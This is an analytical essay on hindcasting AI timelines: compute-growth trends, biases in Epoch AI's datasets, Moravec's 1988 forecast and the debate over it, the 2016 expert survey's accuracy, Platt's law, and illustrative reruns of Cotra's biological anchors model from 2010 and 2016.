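Before 2010, researchers' compute had grown roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After that, it grew 4.1-fold a year, and better chips explain only part of that growth. Chip price-performance rises tenfold every 7.6 years, or about 35% a year, which leaves a factor of about three for bigger budgets and longer runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that hardware investment in the largest run grows about threefold a year, which is consistent with that remainder.

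OpenAI attributes the growth in training compute mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Few people used GPUs for machine learning before 2012. Most of the leading results used one to eight GPUs from 2012 to 2014, and large-scale results used 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 used much less compute than developers could have used, which left room for growth once they saw that scaling worked. It suggests that growth at the frontier then slowed because runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this account.

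Sevilla and colleagues date the start of the deep learning era to 2010, though many people date it to September 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by 2006, and in 2009 one group did so with a network of 100 million parameters (adjustable weights). By 2010 other researchers had built networks about as deep as AlexNet that clearly beat the previous best results on handwritten digits. The choice of date barely affects the growth rate of training compute, which doubled every 5.6 months measured from 2010 and every 5.7 months measured from 2012.

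### When the break became visible

A forecaster at the end of 2010 could not have found the break in the compute record, even with today's list of systems. Sevilla and colleagues' trend through 2009 has compute doubling every 21.3 months. Adding seven systems from 2010 and 2011 changes the doubling time to 19.6 months, with an interval of 16 to 25, which looks like the old trend continuing. This is not a sensitive test, though, because two unusual years have little effect on a straight line fitted to sixty years of data.

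AlexNet could have been the first warning that the earlier trend no longer held. The trend line fitted to data through 2011 reaches about 4×10^15 FLOP by September 2012, and AlexNet used more than a hundred times that. Someone carefully compiling the data might still have dismissed it as an outlier, since OpenAI's researchers later aimed only for the right power of ten when estimating systems from before 2012.

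If compute starts doubling every 6 months instead of every 20, the new trend line rises above the old one by a factor of 2.6 a year. The gap reaches tenfold, about the error in the older estimates, after two and a half years, and a hundredfold after almost five. If the break came in 2010, someone compiling the data would have had grounds to suspect it by late 2012 and a fairly safe case by the end of 2014. By 2016 the evidence was clear. Sevilla and colleagues' fit to 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, with an interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months, well below the old 20 months.

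These dates assume that somebody was compiling the data. OpenAI published the fast rate in 2018 but had no older systems to compare it with. In November 2019 it added data back to 1959 and first described two eras, with compute doubling about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months after. This was about nine years after the break happened and some five years after someone compiling the data could have been fairly sure of it.

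The published growth rate then changed several times. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes OpenAI's original doubling time as 3.5 months, which OpenAI later changed to 3.4. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. He put the doubling time since 2018 at more than two years. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about six months.

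Much of the disagreement comes from a few game-playing systems. Sevilla and colleagues treat the largest systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate trend that began two to three orders of magnitude above the main one and doubled about every 10 months. They say they first picked these systems by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match. In early 2016 AlphaGo was a single point, and a forecaster could not know whether it was an outlier or the start of a trend. How to treat such systems remained unclear for years. Epoch AI estimates that growth at the frontier since 2018 has been 4.2-fold a year without two later versions of AlphaGo and 3.3-fold with them.

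### Spending, algorithms and tests

Nobody had compiled figures for spending on training at either date. A forecaster in late 2016 could have estimated spending from chip prices and the chip-days in the table above, which rise about 2,000-fold from 2012 to 2016. Later estimates vary with the method. OpenAI thought in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while an estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite puts AlphaGo Zero alone at $35 million. The second figure may be higher because it is based on the price of renting computer time instead of buying chips.

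A forecaster in 2010 had no general study of algorithmic progress. The first, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, came out in 2013, so a forecaster in 2016 could have used it. Its domains included chess and factoring large numbers, and most were outside machine learning. Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra as saying that she knew the results through Paul Christiano, who thought they were consistent with the compute needed for a fixed result halving every 13 to 36 months. That would be a 10-fold to 600-fold gain over ten years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models this compute halves about every 8 months, which would be a gain of about 33,000-fold over ten years.

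A strict 2016 hindcast shouldn't use the 13-to-36-month range without comment, because Christiano's summary was published in Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra set Grace's study aside partly because its results were hard to convert into a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed task. A 2016 forecaster would have had to make that conversion and guess whether neural networks behaved like chess programs.

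Forecasters had no estimate of algorithmic progress in neural networks in 2010 or 2016, because Hernandez and Brown published the first one in 2020. Their baseline, AlexNet, did not yet exist in 2010, but by 2016 anyone with a few GPUs could have made a similar measurement.

Forecasters could easily find benchmark scores for individual tasks. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, when the winning system had a top-5 error of 28%, meaning that its five guesses left out the correct label for 28% of photographs. By December 2015 the winning error rate had fallen to 3.6%. Speech recognition, handwriting and language had their own tests. No one had put such scores on a common scale, as Ho and colleagues did in 2025, so a forecaster could describe progress on each test but not progress in general.

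The next table collects the best sources for all six inputs. The last column gives the stage that each input had reached by 2016.

| Input | Best source in 2010 | Best source in 2016 | Value accepted now | Stage by 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | Sandberg and Bostrom (2008): tenfold every 7.7 years | AI Impacts (March 2015): tenfold every 4 years over 25 years, slower recently | Tenfold every 7.6 to 9.8 years for GPUs | In use in forecasts |
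| Training compute | Individual papers, no series | Individual papers, no series; two of them imply a doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 20 months before 2010, every 6 after | Scattered facts |
| Spending on training | Nothing | Chip counts in individual papers | About threefold a year for the largest run | Scattered facts |
| Algorithmic progress | No general study | Grace (2013): on Christiano's later reading, compute halves every 13 to 36 months, mostly outside machine learning | Compute halves every 8 months for language models (interval 5 to 14) | Compiled, but not for neural networks |
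| The brain's computation | Moravec (1988): 10^13 operations a second; Kurzweil (2001): 2×10^16 | The same two | None agreed | In use in forecasts |
| AI benchmarks | ImageNet contest (2010): 28% top-5 error | ImageNet contest (December 2015): 3.6% | The scores stand; a common scale dates from 2025 | Compiled test by test |

### How today's datasets distort the past

Analysts who reconstruct these inputs will probably start from Epoch AI's database, which grew out of Sevilla and colleagues' list. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, in June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The early entries come mostly from textbooks and reviews, so they are models that later writers thought important.

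Epoch AI includes a model for its historical significance even if it performed worse than its rivals at the time, citing neural-network breakthroughs as an example. It excludes any system without a learning component, which rules out chess programs that relied purely on search, the kind of AI that impressed people in Moravec's day. The pre-2010 series therefore shows the ancestry of deep learning more than the field as a forecaster saw it in 2010.

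Citation counts also bring in hindsight. A paper can qualify as notable by passing 5,000 citations (1,000 according to Epoch AI's *AI models*, the database's main page), which may happen long after publication. Other rules favor models that used more compute: a model can qualify because its training cost over a million dollars, and if a model comes in several sizes, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute. These rules help track the frontier but probably make typical recent models look larger than they were. Sevilla and colleagues, however, thought a bigger sample would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010 and shorten the recent one, so their own list may understate how much growth in compute sped up.

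Many developers don't report compute. Of 70 notable models from 2023, Epoch AI had figures for 44. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how its staff fill such gaps, mainly with the two methods that OpenAI used on AlexNet. The methods can agree closely. For the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, Epoch AI counts 7.0×10^18 FLOP and OpenAI counts 7.7×10^18.

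Other figures need much more guesswork. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI's researchers knew the production model was trained on far more data than the one in the paper, so they multiplied their result by 32. That is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of a range from 10 to 100. Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates "speculative", which means the true figure could be about 30 times higher or lower.

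Such errors matter less for a growth rate than for a level. If the estimate at one end of a ten-year record is wrong by a factor of ten, a measured growth of 4.1-fold a year should be 3.3-fold or 5.2-fold, depending on the direction of the error. But an analyst who starts a forecast from the compute of the largest run in 2016 would start with the full tenfold error.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. It warns against using these estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute, because the estimates are derived from that relationship. A hindcast that used them to test whether compute predicts scores would have the same problem.

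The database also changes as Epoch AI adds and corrects entries. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that the trends on its live chart no longer match those first published. Removing models released after the vantage date does not restore an old version, because the remaining entries include models and estimates that nobody had collected by then.

Epoch AI calculated the growth rate of training compute using only models released up to June 2020, and got 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives about 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10^25, which is between the two. But a forecaster who looked for a published rate in June 2020 would have found OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, which gives nearly 3×10^26,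 about 14 times Epoch AI's estimate.

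## What forecasters published at the time

A forecast published in 1988 can't contain anything people learned after 1988, which makes old forecasts a useful control for reconstructed ones. An analyst who starts a model in 2016 can compare its output with what researchers wrote that year. If the reconstruction is much closer to the truth than any forecast from the time, either the model is unusually good or later knowledge has leaked into it, and the analyst should look for a leak.

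The weakness of this control is that somebody has to choose the old forecasts in hindsight. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of the field. They concluded that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast at the time but was wildly inaccurate, while Dreyfus, an outsider, was prescient. An analyst looking for a good old forecast today will find Dreyfus, even though a reader in the 1960s would probably have trusted the Dartmouth group.

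People can also remember past forecasters as less accurate than they were. The best-known public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 gave dates that were too early. But in the 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made those predictions. Most of the computer scientists he surveyed thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

### Moravec's hardware forecast

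The old forecast closest to today's compute-based models is in Moravec's *Mind Children*. As Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he started with the retina, because researchers knew what it does, and estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match its detection of edges and motion. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion (10^13) operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended a chart of falling computing costs to the point where a machine that fast became affordable.

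The book projected that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The price therefore falls tenfold every five years, the same long-run rate that Nordhaus later measured. At that rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only five years. In the 1990s Moravec raised his own estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion operations a second. He had scaled up from the retina by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger.

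The supercomputer forecast came true. Yudkowsky dates this to 2008, but Moravec puts it earlier. He writes that several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and that in 2004 Virginia Tech passed that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. His trend implied that a $6 million machine would not reach that speed until about 2011, so on this account he was about seven years too cautious.

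He was probably too cautious about the personal computer as well. If price-performance rises tenfold every 7.6 years from the level of AlexNet's graphics cards in 2012, a card at the same price reaches 10 trillion FLOP a second around 2018. This calculation is only illustrative and uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

Anyone who cites this success should also count Moravec's other forecasts. The table lists the main ones. Those from 1974 and the end of the 1970s come from his 2004 recollections.

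| Written | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A machine as powerful as the brain, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 10 |
| 1978 | Enough computing power in ten years, and human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade" | About 10 |
| End of the 1970s | Enough power in a supercomputer, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent | About 20 |
| 1988 | Enough power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | 22 and 42 |
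| 1998 | Enough power in cheap machines in the 2020s | 22 to 32 |
| 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 | 41 |

Moravec made the 1978 forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), using much the same reasoning as in the book. He compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and found the computer too slow by a factor of 1.6 million, or about 100,000 after allowing for its greater flexibility. He thought industry could already close a millionfold gap within ten years, but nobody paid for such a machine. People who remember only the 1988 forecast will therefore think better of his method than its full record justifies.

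### The dispute over what he predicted

Readers of *Mind Children* disagree about whether it gives a date for AI, which would be harder to check than a date for hardware. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI (AI with human-level general intelligence) "in 2010 or thereabouts". Several people objected in the comments, including Christiano, who thought Yudkowsky had misread the sentence about the supercomputer. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

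Other passages in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) suggest an even later date. Page 68 has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and a published description of the book also says machines will reach human equivalence within forty years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book and concluded that the forty years referred to computing power in a personal computer. On page 70 he found a separate claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038. The robot Moravec describes there would reason far better than a person and see and move about as well as one.

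The pseudonymous writer Gwern drew on a different text, in which Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. Gwern took this to mean that researchers could begin the real work only once they had the hardware, and that the work would then take time. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998, as the earlier one came to look less likely. That is a fair answer to Gwern, but it doesn't explain pages 68 and 70, which Moravec wrote in 1988.

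Moravec's recollections also count against the 2010 reading. He writes that by the mid-1980s it seemed unlikely that AI researchers would ever get a supercomputer for their work, and that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics. Someone who believed this had little reason to expect AI as soon as a supercomputer was fast enough. But he wrote this in 2004, when 2010 would already have looked like a poor forecast.

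The text therefore fits 2028 to 2038 better than 2010. If Moravec meant 2010, he was wrong by at least sixteen years, but if he meant 2028 or 2038, it is too early to score him. An analyst who uses him as a control has to decide which reading to use before grading him, and should state that choice.

### Yudkowsky's argument about timing

Yudkowsky's main objection doesn't depend on which date Moravec meant. He argues that the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available over time, how fast people's knowledge of cognition and algorithms grows, and how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. In symbols, let C(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power required given that knowledge. AI becomes possible in the first year when

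C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec could graph C, but nobody had a graph of K, and people knew almost nothing about R. Yudkowsky says that ignorance of K or R alone is enough to spoil the forecast.

He illustrates the point with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were certainly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the current minimum.

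Moravec in effect set R at 10^13 operations a second, regardless of what people knew. Yudkowsky thinks skilled designers could manage with much less. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast computer can imitate many slow parallel parts by doing their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires.

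But designers who know too little may need far more computing power than the brain uses, or may fail no matter how much they have. On Moravec's trend, the date would have moved to about 2025 if designers with 2010's knowledge had needed 10^16 operations a second, and to about 1995 if they had needed 10^10.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed with him. He argued that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In the notation above, McCarthy thought K was the obstacle and Moravec thought C was. Only Moravec's view produced a date, because only C had a trend to extend. A forecast can therefore be precise just because one input was easy to measure.

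In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing power. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort going into AI by only a few, so he thinks hardware probably explains more of the progress. He says forecasters should also use labour and time, but give computing power "pride of place".

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that steady research effort still produces a steady stream of new algorithms, so slow growth in effort doesn't mean that algorithms matter little. Like Yudkowsky with his Go example, she doubted that extra computing power alone would let old algorithms match new ones. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that a new algorithm mainly raises that point. Kosoy saw a difficulty for Moravec in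 this, because if researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever hardware they have, human-level AI should have followed soon after computers matched his estimate of the brain's computing power.

Shulman's argument supports using computing power to predict the pace of progress. Yudkowsky's objection is about the threshold, and a forecaster could be right about the pace and still have no idea how far away the threshold is.

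### Whether the forecast looks good beside its rivals

Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He reads Moravec as predicting AI between 2010 and 2020, and finds this impressive for 1988, when he thinks most people believed such AI was nowhere near and not worth thinking about. His own median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he inferred from Yudkowsky's essay a median between 2025 and 2040. If Yudkowsky is right, Moravec's prediction looks even better. Karnofsky admits that in 1990 he would have given a later date than Moravec, out of general caution.

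This defence depends heavily on when AI arrives and on which other forecasts Moravec's is compared with. If AI arrives in 2060, the middle of Karnofsky's range for Moravec (2015) is 45 years too early, while a 1988 forecast of 2100 would be 40 years too late. If AI arrives in 2035, the errors are 20 and 65 years, and Moravec's forecast is much closer. Karnofsky is therefore grading an old forecast against new forecasts. His argument answers the narrower charge that a method must be bad because Moravec used something like it, but he says it gives no evidence that Cotra's model is correct.

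### The survey of 2016

A survey avoids some of the trouble with famous individuals, because the researchers choose whom to ask before anyone knows who is right. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Alexander (2023) reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that 352 researchers replied. The questions were also free of hindsight, because they covered what people in 2016 thought worth asking about, including folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds.

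Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 of the tasks in February 2023. The next table shows the language tasks, with the median answers turned into calendar years.

| Task | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Yes |
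| Translate as well as bilingual people | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | No |
| Write a high school essay that earns high marks | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | No |
| Write good Python code | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Yes |
| Translate a language new to the system | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | No |
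| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 | No |

Levermore judged that AI systems had met three of the tasks with a median date of 2026 at least three years early, but had not yet met two with a median date of 2023. The researchers got the order partly wrong even among language tasks. Levermore made these judgments, which he calls somewhat subjective, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

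Across all 32 tasks, Levermore counted 10 successes, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Text and coding had moved faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of his post. Making every forecast 1.5 times as long worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening every forecast by the same factor worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers had the overall pace about right. Shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the researchers also knew which areas would move fastest.

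The researchers' forecasts look less impressive against another baseline. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI systems actually met, would have scored about 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down slightly worsens the researchers' score. Still, the researchers showed more skill at judging how much AI would achieve in six years than at judging which tasks it would achieve. Even that skill may have been partly luck. According to a summary of Alexander's essay, respondents to a repeat survey in 2022 often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached.

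The survey serves as a control because it gives an analyst a specific number to compare with a reconstruction. If a 2016 model predicts that AI will write good Python code in 2022, four years before the median researcher's forecast, the analyst should be able to point to information available in 2016 that explains the difference.

The survey's long-range answers are less firm. When Grace and her colleagues asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2056, forty years ahead. When they asked for the chance of human-level AI within forty years, the median answer was 30%. The wording also changed the forecast for AI writing a top-forty song within ten years, from a 50% chance to 27.5%. An analyst who compares a model with "what researchers thought in 2016" has to choose a wording, and that choice can affect the result as much as the model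 does.

### Whether AI is always thirty years away

Old forecasts may share a bias. Platt's law, which Yudkowsky attributes to the writer Charles Platt, holds that people always predict strong AI thirty years from the date of the forecast. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge mentioned the law in a 1993 speech in which he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Cotra's median forecast, published in 2020, was 2050, exactly thirty years later. Yudkowsky suspects that her model had enough adjustable parameters for this psychological bias to determine its result.

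Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the claim that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is closely related to the law. Their database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year with a 50% chance. About 36% of the predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range, but gaps of fifty years between forecasts were also common. The data did not support the idea that forecasters expect AI near the end of their own lives, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

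Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) best-known conclusion was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. The column they read as "expert" recorded how a person had reached the prediction, and one of its entries was reliance on expert authority. Moravec, Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and said Grace could find it because the data was public. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

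| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

If the forecasts within 75 years had been spread evenly, about 16% of all forecasts would have fallen 10 to 25 years ahead. Just over a third did, so the tendency is real, but it varies widely between groups, and Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". Moravec's forecasts don't fit Platt's law either. They were about ten years ahead in the 1970s and about forty in 1999.

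Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest, and took this as a warning about recent ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes most long-range forecasts from the failed group.

Karnofsky also disputes that the law fits the evidence. He thought a trend line through a chart of past forecasts would put Cotra's date more than thirty years out. His own median was forty years, and he knew people who had used her model and got fifteen or less. He accepts the weaker observation that forecasters have long said "a few decades", but replies that this was reasonable if AI does arrive around 2060 or earlier.

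Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away don't by themselves prove bias. If a forecaster believes AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is thirty years away in 1990, in 2000 and in 2020, and the forecaster has made no mistake. But this doesn't excuse a forecaster who claims to have derived the date from a hardware trend, because hardware improves every year and the date should come closer. An analyst can check a model for the same fault by running it from several vantage dates and seeing whether the forecast date stays fixed or recedes as the vantage date advances.

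## Running the biological anchors model from 2010 and 2016

An analyst can hindcast Cotra's biological anchors model because nearly every input is an explicit number that can be re-estimated from an earlier date. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) forecasts the year when the compute a well-funded developer can buy (the budget) will reach the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods (the requirement). According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra has in mind a single trained model whose effects would come from running many copies.

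### The requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and treated its development as a training run. It isn't clear which part of that development should count as training, so she gave weight to six possible answers. The table lists Epoch AI's summary of each.

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight | Median (FLOP) |
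|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after at most 17 minutes of experience | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3×10^34 |
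| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | 10% | Not given |

The evolution and lifetime figures come from counting operations directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. Her first estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP. She thought this was too low because engineered systems are rarely as efficient as their natural counterparts. It also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would already be transformative, which it evidently wasn't. She therefore raised the median tenfold.

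The neural network anchors estimate training computation by multiplying the computation a model does per "subjective second" by the number of subjective seconds it needs for training. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. The number of seconds depends on the size of the network and on the horizon length, the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. The horizon for a true-or-false question may be no longer than the question itself, but it is far longer for a task whose results take months to appear. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the median requirement about 300-fold. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

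Adding up the anchors' weights, starting with the smallest anchor, locates the median of the combined distribution. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors total 30%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the sum to about 45% at 3×10^34 FLOP, so the median is a little higher. Kokotajlo, in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, puts it at 10^35 FLOP, the amount that Cotra thought had an even chance of being enough with 2020 methods.

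### The budget and the formula

Three trends then bring the requirement and the budget together. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. Spending on the largest run would jump between 2020 and 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a ceiling she took from projects such as the Manhattan Project. With R for the 2020 requirement, h for the halving time, S(t) for spending in year t and P(t) for FLOP per dollar in year t, transformative AI is affordable when

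R × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h) ≤ S(t) × P(t)

With the full distribution of R, the model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid appearing too precise.

A shortened version of the model, which replaces the distribution over compute requirements with a single value of 10^35 FLOP, gives nearly the same date. If a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, the requirement halves every three years, and spending reaches its cap of about $210 billion by 2040, then the compute that spending can buy meets the requirement in 2050, at about 10^32 FLOP. The 2020 price is an assumption, but the dates are close enough to use the shortened version for reruns.

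### The inputs at the earlier dates

The reruns below are illustrative calculations, not published hindcasts. They use historical records where they exist and Cotra's 2020 assumptions otherwise.

| Input | 2010 run | 2016 run | Available at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement with 2020 methods | 10^35 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP | No |
| Halving time from better algorithms | 3 years | 3 years | Not in 2010; in 2016 only from fields outside neural networks |
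| FLOP per dollar | 10^16 | 3×10^16 | Roughly |
| Growth in FLOP per dollar | Tenfold every 7.7 years | Tenfold every 4 years, or every 10 | Yes |
| Largest budget | $1 million | $10 million | A guess |
| Growth of the budget | Doubles every 2 years | Doubles every 2 years | No |
| Cap on the budget | $150 billion | $190 billion | US GDP yes, the 1% rule no |

The 2010 estimate of FLOP per dollar is based on the graphics cards that later trained AlexNet, which were on sale by the end of that year. Training AlexNet took 5×10^17 FLOP and 11 card-days, so one card does about 5×10^19 FLOP in three years. If a card costs $500, that is 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Dividing by ten to account for the rest of the computer, electricity and idle time gives 10^16. The 2016 figure is three times higher, in line with the slow recent growth that AI Impacts reported.

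Even the choice of a graphics card relies partly on hindsight. Under Moravec's trend, $10 million would buy 10^13 operations a second in 2010, which is only about 10^14 operations per dollar over three years.

### The 2010 run, step by step

1. Convert the requirement to 2010 methods. Ten years at a three-year halving time is a factor of 10, so 10^35 becomes 10^36 FLOP.
2. Find what the budget buys in 2010. One million dollars at 10^16 FLOP per dollar is 10^22 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 14 powers of ten.
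3. Add up the yearly progress. Algorithms close 0.10 of a power of ten a year, cheaper chips 0.13 and larger budgets 0.15, or 0.38 together.
4. Apply the cap. The budget reaches $150 billion after about 34 years, in 2044, by which time 13.1 of the 14 powers of ten are gone.
5. Close the rest without help from spending. The remaining 0.9 takes four years at 0.23 a year, so the date is 2048.

Starting from 2016, the same steps give 2040 if chips improve tenfold every four years, and 2054 if they improve tenfold every ten years. The next table repeats the calculation for each anchor's median. It leaves out Cotra's limits on how far algorithms and prices can improve, which would make some of the latest dates even later.

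| Requirement with 2020 methods | From 2010 | From 2016, fast chips | From 2016, slow chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10^28 | 2028 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Short horizon, 10^32 | 2039 | 2034 | 2041 |
| Genome, 10^33 | 2042 | 2036 | 2044 |
| Medium horizon, 3×10^34 | 2046 | 2039 | 2052 |
| Centre of the distribution, 10^35 | 2048 | 2040 | 2054 |
| Long horizon, 10^37 | 2057 | 2044 | 2064 |
| Evolution, 10^41 | 2074 | 2055 | 2084 |

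The anchor moves the answer most. From 2010, the lifetime and evolution anchors are 46 years apart. Changing the other inputs one at a time, with the requirement held at 10^35, gives this:

| Change to the 2010 run | Date |
|---|---|
| No change | 2048 |
| Chips improve tenfold every 5.6 years, or every 3.5 | 2043, 2036 |
| Moravec's price of supercomputer time | 2057 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 2 years, or every 16 months | 2044, 2040 |
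| Spending stays at $1 million | 2071 |
| No algorithmic progress after 2010 | 2078 |
| Neither algorithmic progress nor growth in spending | 2118 |

The table omits the starting budget because it doesn't change the date here. Whether the largest run costs $1 million or $100 million in 2010, spending reaches the cap before the required compute becomes affordable, and the date stays at 2048.

A forecaster in 2010 could look up the growth of chip performance, but it moves the date by at most 12 years. Spending and algorithms matter more, and the forecaster had no figures for those. Researchers' compute had been growing roughly in line with Moore's law, which gave little reason to expect budgets to double every two years. With no study of algorithmic progress either, a forecaster who was told Cotra's compute requirement might still have held spending and algorithms constant and arrived at 2118.

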